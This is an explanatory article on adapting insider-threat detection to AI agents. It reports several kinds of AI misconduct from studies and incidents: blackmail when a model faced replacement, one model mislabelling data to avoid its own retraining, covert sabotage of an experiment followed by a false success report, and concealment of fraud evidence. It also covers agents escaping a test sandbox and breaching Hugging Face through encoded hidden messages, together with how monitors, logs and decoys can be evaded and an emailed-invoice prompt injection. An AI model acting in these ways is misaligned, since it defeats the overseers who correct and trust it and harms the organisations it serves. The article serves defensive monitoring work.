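Shaw and Sellers support the model with a 2010 analysis of a database of insiders. In that analysis, 78% of the insiders had at least one negative experience at work before they first communicated with a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over controlled or classified information. The analysis is an unpublished manuscript, and Shaw and Sellers do not give the number of cases.

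If both percentages cover the same people, 14% had their first bad experience at work after contacting the foreign government, so that experience cannot have prompted the contact. The spying may instead have caused the bad experience, since a spy may neglect their regular job and get a poor review.

The definition of a negative experience is also broad, and includes a stressful work environment and interpersonal problems. If 80% of loyal colleagues had similar experiences over the same years, learning that an employee had one would raise the odds that they were a spy by a factor of only 1.15 (92 divided by 80). The actual factor is unknown because there was no comparison group.

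Shaw and Sellers also report that 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention through concerning behaviour. They attribute this to the 2010 analysis, but the same figure and almost the same list of behaviours appear in the US Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* of 2005. That study covered 49 acts of sabotage between 1996 and 2002. In 85% of the cases the insider had a grievance beforehand, and in 57% others saw the insider as disgruntled.

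The researchers left out incidents whose main motive was financial gain or theft, so their sample was likely to include many angry people. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) found very different results among 83 people, many of them spies, who were convicted of taking material from the US Department of Defense without permission.

| | Sabotage, 49 cases (US Secret Service and CERT) | Taking defence material, 83 cases (Jaros and colleagues) |
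|---|---|---|
| Event that helped set off the act | 92%, most often at work | 24% at work, 10% in a relationship, 5% another personal loss |
| Revenge among the motives | 84% | 16% |
| Someone noticed worrying behaviour | 80% | 39% |
| Someone outside the plot knew about it | 31% | 25% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in method. The Secret Service and CERT had investigators' files and interviews, and left cases with missing information out of each percentage. Jaros and colleagues used only public sources, so they probably missed some events, and they calculated percentages out of all 83 cases. They also counted an event only if it contributed to the decision to take the material, which is a stricter test than whether something bad had happened at work. Even so, a programme built on the assumption that every insider will look like an angry saboteur is likely to miss many thieves and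 spies.

Debt was also a weaker sign than people often assume. Money was the most common motive in the defence cases, for 40 of the 83 people, but only 21 showed any of the financial problems that count against an applicant for a security clearance. Jaros and colleagues conclude that the motive was greed more than debt. Only 12 showed the corresponding warning signs for alcohol, a much smaller share than in the study that Shaw and Sellers cite, where 20 of 24 convicted spies had drinking problems. However, the two studies may have set different thresholds.

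Some indicators in the defence cases described the crime itself. All 83 people had shown behaviour that matched a warning sign about handling protected information, as expected of people convicted of taking it. Jaros and colleagues point out that by the time such behaviour appears, it is probably too late to intervene.

The CERT repository is much larger but raises similar problems. Gardner and colleagues list its most common stressors as termination (375 incidents), resignation (245), a change of position within the organisation (55), mergers and acquisitions (43) and emerging financial problems (33). The most common concerning behaviour was going to work for a competitor (89 incidents), ahead of disgruntlement (57). Resignation may not be a source of stress, since an engineer who wants to take designs to a rival has to leave at some point and may have decided on the theft first. Courts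 can also document job changes more easily than unhappiness, so these counts may overstate the importance of job changes.

### Can the model predict anything?

Shaw and Sellers admit that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", but they suggest giving people points for the risks in each category and comparing the total with known cases. To test such a score, researchers would need to apply it to convicted insiders, to people whom investigators had suspected and cleared, and to ordinary staff, without telling the raters who belonged to which group. They would then need to follow employees over time to see whether those with high scores caused more harm.

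The evidence so far falls well short of that. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on predispositions and interviewed nine specialists. They found solid evidence that some traits are associated with insider attacks, but the effects are likely to be small. Much of the research relies on individual cases or on assessments made after people have offended. The report's preface calls the critical-path model descriptive rather than predictive.

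*Our Approach*, guidance from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, is harsher. It states that the critical path "cannot be used to make predictions", detect malicious insiders proactively or generate risk scores, because nobody has validated it empirically for those purposes.

Shaw (2024), in *From Research to Practice and Back Again*, responds that the model's developers never meant it to be the definitive way to assess insider risk, but that it has been a "useful heuristic". Shaw also quotes MITRE as crediting the model with encouraging analysts to consider the whole person. A checklist can prompt good questions even if its total score means little.

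But Shaw's tools do produce total scores. Scoring a case takes about two hours with one tool and 20 minutes with a shorter version. Shaw reports that different analysts using the longer tool give similar scores, and that scores from the shorter one correlate closely with those from the longer one. So the scores are consistent, but that isn't evidence that people with high scores go on to do harm.

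Shaw's work on disgruntlement comes closer to a real comparison. Shaw defines disgruntlement as levels of anger, blame and victimisation that differ significantly from those of a person's peers, and reports that it separates merely unhappy employees from those who have shown signs of insider risk. But those signs are themselves only warning signs, so the finding mostly links one indicator to others.

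Shaw has also added new stressors in response to practitioners' feedback, including leadership changes, redundancies and the COVID-19 pandemic. Each is plausible, but a pandemic puts pressure on everybody, and the more kinds of stress the model includes, the easier it is to find one in any employee's file. Shaw runs an insider-risk consultancy and has an interest in the model's success, as critics of a rival method might too.

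Discarding the model would be wrong. Someone who threatens a colleague or is plainly in distress needs attention whether or not they will become an insider threat. In both case studies in the table, a quarter to a third of offenders let someone else know what they were doing, and a colleague willing to report it is more useful than a score.

### Which signs an agent can show

Most of the personal indicators have no counterpart in an AI agent. An agent has no debts and cannot enjoy money, go through a divorce, lose a parent or develop a drinking problem. If an insider-threat programme uses software built around these indicators to monitor agents, many fields will be blank, and the programme should not treat the blanks as reassuring.

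Resentment is dangerous in people partly because it lasts, so a grudge from March can lead to sabotage in October. A model can write resentful sentences, but if its weights are frozen and it begins every task afresh, it carries nothing over from earlier tasks. If it keeps a memory, an analyst can read that memory and look for past disputes instead of guessing at a mood.

The documents and messages an agent reads are loosely comparable to an employee's suspicious contacts, but they can work faster. A single email can redirect an agent, whereas a foreign intelligence officer has to win an employee over. Rule-breaking is the sign that applies best to agents, though it is evidence of what an agent does and little evidence of why.

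The remaining factor is situational pressure, which an organisation can put on an agent by threatening to replace it, giving it a goal that conflicts with its other instructions, or overruling its objections. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a real incident that looks a lot like retaliation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into changing his mind. If an employee had done this, an investigator would call the rejection a stressor.

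### The blackmail experiment

The best-known test of such pressure is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, which covered 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and had instructions to pursue a particular goal. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other scenarios tested whether models would leak secrets or let someone die.

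The researchers also varied the pressure. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. When they removed both, they found no harmful behaviour in the situations they tested. Researchers can't make this comparison with human insiders, because no employer can put the same person through the same week with and without a demotion. Case files can show only that stress often came before the offence.

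But the scenario was highly artificial. The researchers placed the threat and the means of blackmail close together in a short set of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Real mailboxes are full of irrelevant material, and employees can usually talk to someone. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and knew of no comparable case in real use at the time.

It is also unclear whether the models took the situation at face value. Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This suggests that it was not just playing along with an obvious exercise, although what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behaviour.

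Anthropic researchers later offered an explanation that has little to do with grievance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had barely covered tool use, so in scenarios involving tools the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way AI characters tend to in its training text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

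If that is right, an agent can appear to be on the critical path because it learned from stories about people and machines that were. The pressure still matters, since it prompts the behaviour, but a small change in wording, such as a different name for the agent, may matter as much. An organisation that calls its accounts agent "Alex" should therefore test it under that name, even though no one would expect a new name to change how honest an employee is.

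The explanation also suggested remedies. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. This only reduced its average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and led to better behaviour on a broader set of tests.

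A low score on a famous test, such as the blackmail test, may mean only that the developer trained for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

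### Later models under pressure

By the summer of 2026 the original blackmail scenario had become much less effective, so Lynch and colleagues searched for new ones. One of their simulations follows the critical path almost stage by stage. An agent working on a fictional research project objected twice to an experiment because it thought the work might harm the model under study. The project leader overruled the agent and restricted its posting in the team's discussion channel. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, and reported that everything had gone well.

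Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs. This is much easier for an insider-risk team to deal with than sabotage, because the agent reports what it did.

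These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents will act against their employers in real workplaces. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they developed the scenario by testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model with a low rate might fail more often in a different version. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in seven of those and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much.

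Another simulation put no pressure on the agent. The founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up its records, which showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. DeepSeek V4 altered records in a way that could hide evidence in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The agents that did this had no grievance and nothing to gain. They were doing what the user asked, so a programme that looked only for unhappy agents would have missed them.

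It is therefore worth testing agents under pressure before deployment and recording the pressures they face afterwards. If the accounts agent has instructions to clear every overdue invoice by Friday and never to pay without a purchase order, an analyst can see the conflict in advance and remove it. This is the most useful part of the model's account of stressors that still applies to AI agents, and it requires no theory of what the agent feels.

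### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. An organisation that stores this text has a kind of evidence that no insider-threat programme for humans has had. Human saboteurs sometimes confide in a friend, but they do not give their employer a running account of their plans.

The commentary can be frank. In the research simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the experiment openly would alert the team, so the key was "to intervene subtly". When writing its report, it considered mentioning the change and decided not to. The record of its actions would show that it had altered a file, which might have been a mistake, but its reasoning shows that it intended to deceive. An analyst who read that reasoning in time could have stopped the experiment before anyone relied on the result.

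A model's motive is harder to judge when it writes nothing about it. In one run of the fraud simulation, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure for their final payout. It then read the entry for the payment to the founder, and a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure without approval. When an investor questioned the figure, it drafted a reply that left the payment out, and it later removed the entry. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal a fraud. In another run, the same model recognised that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. The text of the first run isn't enough to tell whether the model missed the problem or noticed it without writing it down.

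A model's reasoning can also leave out what drove its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. People also leave out their real reasons, but an investigator may be more inclined to believe a model's reasoning because it appears to be private thought.

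It helps to check a model's reasoning against its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that this label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview mislabelled the transcripts 86% of the time. On the same transcripts, the error rate fell to 17% when the prompt stated that the opposite label would be used that way. Some Claude models had written that they wanted to prevent the training, and the change in their answers supports this.

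Even when no consequence was stated, Mythos Preview was wrong 28% of the time. In the cases that Lynch and colleagues inspected, the models no longer mentioned training. They usually argued that refusing a bad instruction counted as complying with some higher rule. They might have been reading vague instructions honestly, or rationalising an answer they already favoured. Stricter instructions cut the errors sharply, which suggests that the vagueness mattered. The transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand, so the experiment is weak evidence of which developer's models are more honest in general.

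An agent's written reasoning would be hard to monitor on a large scale even if it were accurate. MITRE warns that software for analysing the language and sentiment of employees' messages flags too much irrelevant material to find insiders efficiently, though it can help establish intent once something else has raised suspicion. Similarly, an agent investigating fraud will often write about fraud, so a filter that looks for sinister words will repeatedly flag it. A better filter would look for plans to hide something from the user, but the experiments here do not show how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

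Agents may also write out less of their reasoning in future. AISI's December 2026 study of pre-release models, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An organisation that relies on this evidence should check how much of the agent's reasoning still appears in the text whenever it changes models.

Hijacked agents differ because their reasoning may contain no ill intent, even when it is complete and truthful. Suppose the accounts agent receives an emailed invoice stating that a supplier has changed banks. The agent might reason that the supplier's details are out of date, that an incorrect payment would cause trouble, and that it should update the record before paying. A conscientious employee might reason the same way. The source of the instruction reveals the attack, since nobody in the accounts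 department asked for the change. The reasoning is still useful if it mentions the invoice, because the analyst then knows which document to examine.

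## Signs in the activity record, and decoys

A hijacked agent can reason honestly and still do harm. Most human insiders never write down their plans, so insider-risk programmes also monitor what people do on the organisation's systems. The usual technical indicators are access to files outside a person's role, bulk copying, work at odd hours, new privileges, tampering with logs, and transfers of data by email or removable media such as USB sticks. Most of these are logged, so software can look for them without anyone having to judge a colleague's mood.

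### How known insiders took and damaged data

Gardner and colleagues list the five methods that insiders in the CERT repository used most often to take data out of an organisation.

| Method | Incidents | Can an AI agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 141 | Yes, if it has a mail tool |
| Removable media | 90 | Rarely, since somebody has to carry the device away |
| Paper | 80 | Only by printing something for a person to collect |
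| Web | 61 | Yes, if it can reach outside sites |
| Speech | 42 | Only if it can make calls |

Removable media, paper and speech make up 212 of these 414 entries, or just over half. Some of the work of watching people, such as searching bags, is therefore irrelevant to agents, and a security team can concentrate on the network. But an agent can also pass data through any tool it can write to and an outsider can read, such as a shared calendar, a support ticket or a public code repository. Email may rank first partly because it leaves good evidence for a court.

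The most common methods of sabotage were modifying critical data (135 incidents), deleting it (91), overloading or disabling systems through denial-of-service attacks (79), inserting malicious code (42) and tricking people through social engineering (35). An agent with the right permissions could do all of these. Modification is especially hard to notice because it looks like ordinary work. In the earlier accounts example, the fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details is a single edit of the kind the agent routinely makes.

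### Signs that carry over to agents

Access outside the role is also a useful warning sign for agents, and it can be a clearer one than it is for people. A finance manager has varied duties and may have a good reason to open almost any financial file. An agent often has one task at a time, and if that task is to match 30 invoices with 30 purchase orders, it has no obvious reason to open the payroll. Gardner and colleagues recommend an inventory of critical assets that records who has access to each one, what kind of access they have and how often someone audits it. For agents, the inventory would also need to record what access each kind of task requires.

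But useful agents also explore. An agent hunting for a missing purchase order may search folders that nobody had in mind when assigning the task. OpenAI makes a similar point about training in its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which says it is hard to say where cheating begins because users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut. One unexpected folder is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the agent reads the folder and then sends something to an address it has never used before.

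Sending data to a new destination is a useful warning sign in both people and agents. So is requesting more privileges, which may be easier to judge in agents. Employees ask for access whenever they change projects, and a system administrator may create accounts every day. Few agents need to create accounts or change permissions, so a single attempt is worth an analyst's time. Denied requests are informative too. A single denial may mean that somebody set up a tool badly, but an agent that tries five other routes after being denied is looking for a way around the rule.

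Changes to logs are the clearest sign, because hardly any business task requires an agent to edit the record of its own activity. An agent that deletes old logs to free up disk space is an exception and needs its own rule.

### Signs that need replacing

The time of an agent's activity reveals little, so it is more useful to check whether the agent had a task. An employee who logs in at 3 a.m. on a Sunday stands out, but an agent may be running then because someone scheduled the job for a quiet time. An agent account that is active with no task assigned deserves attention at any hour.

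Typing rhythm can reveal that someone else is at an employee's keyboard, and door records can reveal that an account was in use at the office while its owner was at home. Agents leave neither sign, but organisations still need to check who is using an agent's account, because a thief may have copied its key. They can check which machine each request came from, and whether every action in the database also appears in the agent's trace.

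Volume and speed still matter but need new limits. A person who opens 500 files in ten minutes is probably copying them, while an agent that does so may be answering a question about last year's spending. A limit designed for people would raise constant false alarms, and a much higher one would let an agent copy everything slowly. Tying the limit to the task makes more sense. A job involving 30 invoices should mean opening roughly 30 invoices, whether it takes a minute or a day. The organisation should also add up the activity of agents that work for the same person or share a key, since 100 agents could open 500 files while each opens only five.

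### When there is no preparation to see

Human insiders often have to prepare. They may collect passwords, test whether a large download triggers a warning, or create a spare account to use after they leave. In the US Secret Service's study of insider incidents in banking and finance, planning was noticeable in 37% of cases. Hindsight may have inflated even this figure.

An agent may skip this stage. It already has its permissions, knows how to use its tools and doesn't need to work up the courage. If the accounts agent opens an invoice with planted instructions, the harmful edit may be its next tool call. If the model was backdoored, the preparation happened during training, perhaps at another company, so the customer's logs contain none of it.

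A misaligned agent is more likely to leave early signs if something blocks it and it has to look for a way around. Otherwise, a detector that waits for several signs may find only one, after the agent has already done harm such as stealing money. Software needs to check an agent's calls as they happen, because a weekly review designed for people would come too late.

### What the log must contain

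An ordinary database log might record that an account called "accounts-agent" changed a supplier's bank details at 02:14. An analyst can't tell from this whether anything was wrong. To see the signs above, the organisation needs to record several more things about each action:

- A separate identity for the agent, so that the analyst can tell its actions from those of its user and of other agents.
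- The person it was acting for and the task they gave it. Without these, nobody can say whether an action went beyond the task.
- Each tool call with its arguments and result. "Sent an email" is useless if the recipient and attachment are missing.
- The text the agent had just read, or at least an exact copy of each document and a note of when the agent opened it. This is where a planted instruction would be.
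- The model version, together with the standing instructions in force at the time.

In the accounts example, these entries would show that the agent was working through overdue invoices for a particular clerk, opened an emailed invoice, and changed the bank details in its next call. The analyst would know within minutes which email to examine.

Recording what an agent reads creates a privacy problem. An agent that summarises a mailbox reads messages from customers and colleagues, who may not know that an insider-risk team could see them. Gardner and colleagues point out that under the EU's data-protection law, a programme should collect only the personal information it needs. An organisation could restrict access to the full text, delete it after a few weeks and keep a hash of each document for longer. Deleting the text would also save space, but it would make a slow attack harder to reconstruct.

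The agent must also be unable to alter the log. The software that runs the agent often writes the log too, so a second copy should go to a system the agent has no credentials for.

### What the record showed in the Hugging Face intrusion

The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face left a detailed record of these signs. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. They had proper credentials for Artifactory, so they began as insiders at OpenAI, but they were outside attackers by the time they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives the following sequence.

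| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory | No response mentioned |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights and created two accounts | Found evidence of this on 5 July |
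| 27 June | Swept the network for open connections | An alert fired; responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took the service offline and revoked credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | No alert mentioned |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert fired for unusual identity-related requests; staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

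OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. The alert of 27 June had come two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. The responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue.

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. The signs were probably harder to judge because the agents were in a hacking test, where they were supposed to attack things. A network sweep by the accounts agent would be easier to recognize as suspicious, because its work doesn't call for one. This is a good reason to compare each agent's actions with its task instead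 of using one list of suspicious actions for every agent.

The agents also had a long preparation phase, and much of it involved tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that worked on a problem for longer were also more likely to join in. So an agent that keeps working on a task it can't complete is worth watching, and this sign is easy to log. However, the evidence comes from one unusual test, and the sign may be weaker in an office.

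At Hugging Face, the agents took many actions, but not especially quickly. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of fewer than three a minute over the four and a half days. The busiest day, 11 July, had 7,677 actions, or about five a minute. A limit on actions per minute that allowed for normal automated work could easily have missed the agents.

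Failures might have been a better sign. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' actions achieved nothing. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, says the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems as a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. A detector that flagged only actual damage would have missed those requests.

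noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's longer account, reports that the agents sent commands and stolen data through public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. A filter that blocks sites with bad reputations would let such traffic through. The agents also encoded the data. A simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the encoding. They could do this only because the logs contained the full content of the messages.

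The two accounts of how Hugging Face detected the intrusion differ in emphasis. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that used a language model to sort security alerts, and says that correlating those signals revealed the compromise. According to noze, the later account says that several security systems produced signals, but nobody gave them high enough priority to connect them during the attack. Both could be true if the correlation worked but came late. The agents moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The time of day may be of little use in detecting a subverted agent, but it still affects how quickly people respond to an alert.

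Agents were also harder to tell apart in Artifactory's own log, because many of OpenAI's test runs shared one Artifactory credential by design. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs after the outage in early July. During the cleanup on 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. In most organisations, one such account should be enough to trigger an alert.

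Some agents tried to alter the record of what they had done. OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that a small share of the transcripts they examined were false in places. It is unclear how far these findings conflict, but together they are a good reason to compare an agent's trace with logs kept elsewhere. Even a separate log needs protection, because on 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool.

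OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June.

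After the intrusion, Elastic, which sells detection software, matched each stage of it to rules that its customers can already switch on. This suggests that many of the signs used to detect human attackers also appear when agents attack, but it doesn't show that the rules would have picked out this attack from everything else on the network that weekend.

### Why decoys work on people

The signs described so far all have innocent explanations that an analyst has to rule out. A decoy is a false file, credential or record, such as a spreadsheet of invented salaries or a password for an account that does nothing except raise an alarm. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, which rules out most innocent explanations in advance.

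*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) describes a system the researchers built to produce decoy files automatically. Some files contained logins for accounts that the researchers monitored, and others could send a signal when someone opened them. The researchers wanted decoys to be believable, tempting and easy for a thief to find, without getting in the way of honest users.

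Those aims conflict, because a decoy in a prominent folder is more likely both to attract a thief and to be opened by a colleague by accident. In *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011) studied this trade-off with volunteers. Their work dealt with intruders using someone else's account, who have to search for anything valuable. An insider who already knows where the real files are may never open a decoy.

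When somebody touches a decoy, the evidence is strong because honest people rarely do. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 work sessions a month, 10 of them harmful, and half of the harmful sessions touch a decoy. If honest staff touch one by accident in one session out of 10,000, there will be about six alerts a month, five of them true, and an analyst can easily investigate them all.

### Decoys for agents

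Agents open files much more freely than people do. An agent asked to find everything about a supplier may search a whole drive and read every result, including the decoys. If harmless agents opened decoys in 2% of the sessions in the example, there would be about 200 false alerts alongside the same five true ones. Precision would fall from about 83% to about 2%, making the decoy little better than any other noisy indicator.

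Decoys that an agent has to use should raise fewer false alarms than decoys it only has to read. An agent might read a file containing a password during an innocent search, but few tasks require logging in with that password. A well-meaning agent might still try the password to get its work done. That would be a false alarm about subversion, but the organisation would want to know about it anyway.

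Decoy credentials rely on intruders trying the credentials they find, as the OpenAI agents did. In May they used login tokens that other people had accidentally exposed online. On 10 July they found 14 more in a public dataset, checked that these could make changes on Hugging Face, and shared them with other agents. If one of the 14 had been a decoy, Hugging Face could have received a warning roughly 19 hours before the agents first extracted secrets from its production servers. These were persistent agents in a hacking test, so an ordinary office agent may be less inclined to try someone else's credentials.

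Decoys work only against an agent that goes looking for something. A hijacked agent with precise instructions to change one supplier's bank details would go straight to the real record. Decoys can also mislead agents that are doing nothing wrong. An employee who finds an odd salary spreadsheet may ask a colleague about it, but an agent might copy the invented figures into a report for the board. False credentials carry less of this risk than false business data.

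Agents may also recognise decoys. Models that suspect they are in a test could also be suspicious of a file called "passwords" in an otherwise tidy folder. A subverted agent that avoided the file would raise no alarm, so an untouched decoy is not evidence of good behaviour. Copies of the same model would probably recognise the same decoys, and agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did, could warn one another. An organisation also cannot reduce false alarms by telling its agents which files are decoys, because a subverted agent would read the same list and could avoid them.

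OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but doesn't describe them or give any results. Other organisations can measure false alarms before they rely on a decoy by giving the agent 1,000 harmless tasks in a copy of the real file system and counting how often it touches the decoy. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 false alerts a month in the example above. Testers can also plant instructions that send the agent looking for passwords and see whether it touches the decoy, although an agent with a harmful aim of its own may behave differently.

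## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

Apart from access to decoys, most warning signs in an activity record depend on a comparison with normal behaviour. Opening 500 files is alarming if an employee usually opens 50, but not if they usually open 600. Insider-risk software therefore learns what is normal and scores new activity by how far it departs from that.

### Baselines for people

The simplest baseline is a person's own history. Detection software counts something each day, such as files opened, and calculates the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies. It then scores a new day as z = (x − mean) / standard deviation, where x is the new count. If an employee opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 75 files scores 3.5. A security team might review every day that scores above 3.

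Gardner and colleagues warn that the history used to build a baseline can be too short or too long. In a short history, a database backup or a busy sales week can inflate the baseline. A long one is more likely to include unnoticed malicious activity, which the software then treats as normal. Where work follows daily, weekly or monthly cycles, they suggest time-series methods, which can compare one month-end with another.

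They also recommend comparing people with a peer group, such as colleagues with the same job title or in the same department. One of their cases shows why a person's own history may not be enough. A senior financial analyst came into the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a USB stick. Over two years he took and sold more than two million records. His employer noticed the Sunday visits but thought he was hard-working. Software that built his baseline during those two years would have treated a large Sunday download as normal for him. Comparing him with other senior analysts would probably have worked better, unless their jobs also involved bulk downloads.

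Using several baselines at once is an old idea. NIDES, an early intrusion-detection system from the research institute SRI, learned separate profiles for users, groups, remote computers and the system as a whole. Gardner and colleagues say that a single baseline for everything can hide worrying behaviour, but that one for every person and every purpose may cost too much. They suggest baselines for parts of the organisation as a compromise.

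Sequence models take account of the order in which people do things, which counts ignore. Much of the work on these models goes back to records of the commands people typed on shared computers. For *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. They picked 50 as targets and built a profile from each one's first 5,000 commands. They then inserted stretches typed by the other 20 users into the targets' later commands, as if a colleague had borrowed the account. The researchers tested six detection methods on blocks of 100 commands, without knowing where the insertions were.

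The simplest method looked for commands the account's owner had never used, and gave more weight to those that few other people used. Other methods estimated how often one command followed another. One intruder kept running the commands sed, ln and sh, which the owner had used before but never in that order. The methods based on order reacted strongly to this, but the simplest method did not.

The six methods raised false alarms on 1.4% to 6.7% of the owners' blocks and missed 31% to 66% of the intruders' blocks. Four of them were supposed to keep false alarms to 1%, but none did. The simplest method was the most accurate over much of the range, so a more elaborate model of order does not guarantee better detection.

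The test was deliberately hard, because the intruders were ordinary users doing ordinary work. It tested whether the methods could detect a different person at the keyboard. For AI agents, the closest match to these intruders is a thief using an agent's stolen key. But an insider who turns against an employer keeps their typing habits and favourite commands, so these methods might miss even more insiders than intruders.

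### Choosing the unit for an agent

Programs are easier to baseline than people. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) argued in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* that Unix programs such as sendmail, which handles mail, have a limited job and change less over time than users do. They recorded each program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system, and stored every distinct run of ten consecutive calls. Sendmail used 53 different calls, which could in principle form about 10¹⁷ such runs, but its normal behaviour contained only 1,318.

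An AI agent has a job and a fixed list of tools, as a program does, but it takes instructions in ordinary language and may reach the same result by several routes, as a person does. It is also less obvious what an agent's baseline should describe, because one employee usually has one account for years, while an agent's account may cover several models and dozens of kinds of task.

Suppose an agent reads 20 files on the 90% of days when it has small tasks and 2,000 on the 10% when it has large ones. Its mean is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 218 files a day, and its standard deviation is 594. One day it has a small task but copies 1,000 files. That is (1,000 − 218) / 594, or about 1.3, standard deviations above the mean, which no analyst would look at. Even 2,000 files would be only 3 standard deviations above the mean.

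The mean of 218 files is misleading because the agent never reads close to that many. If the software compares the day with other small tasks, which have a mean of 20 files and a standard deviation of 5, reading 1,000 files gives a score of (1,000 − 20) / 5 = 196.

Separate baselines for different kinds of task only work if each task is labelled by kind. The label should come from the person or scheduler that assigned the work, because a subverted agent could describe a small task as a large one. Even with correct labels, theft during a large task is still hard to detect, since 50 extra files among 2,000 may be within the usual variation.

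Task is only one of the possible units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | Reason to use it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Most logs already record it | Different tasks and models mixed together |
| Model version | A new model may work differently | One model doing several unrelated jobs |
| Standing instructions | They define the agent's job | Changes in its memory or in the material it reads |
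| Tool set | It limits what the agent can do | Misuse of a tool the agent is supposed to have |
| Task | It sets the expected files, recipients and actions | Harm that looks like part of the task |

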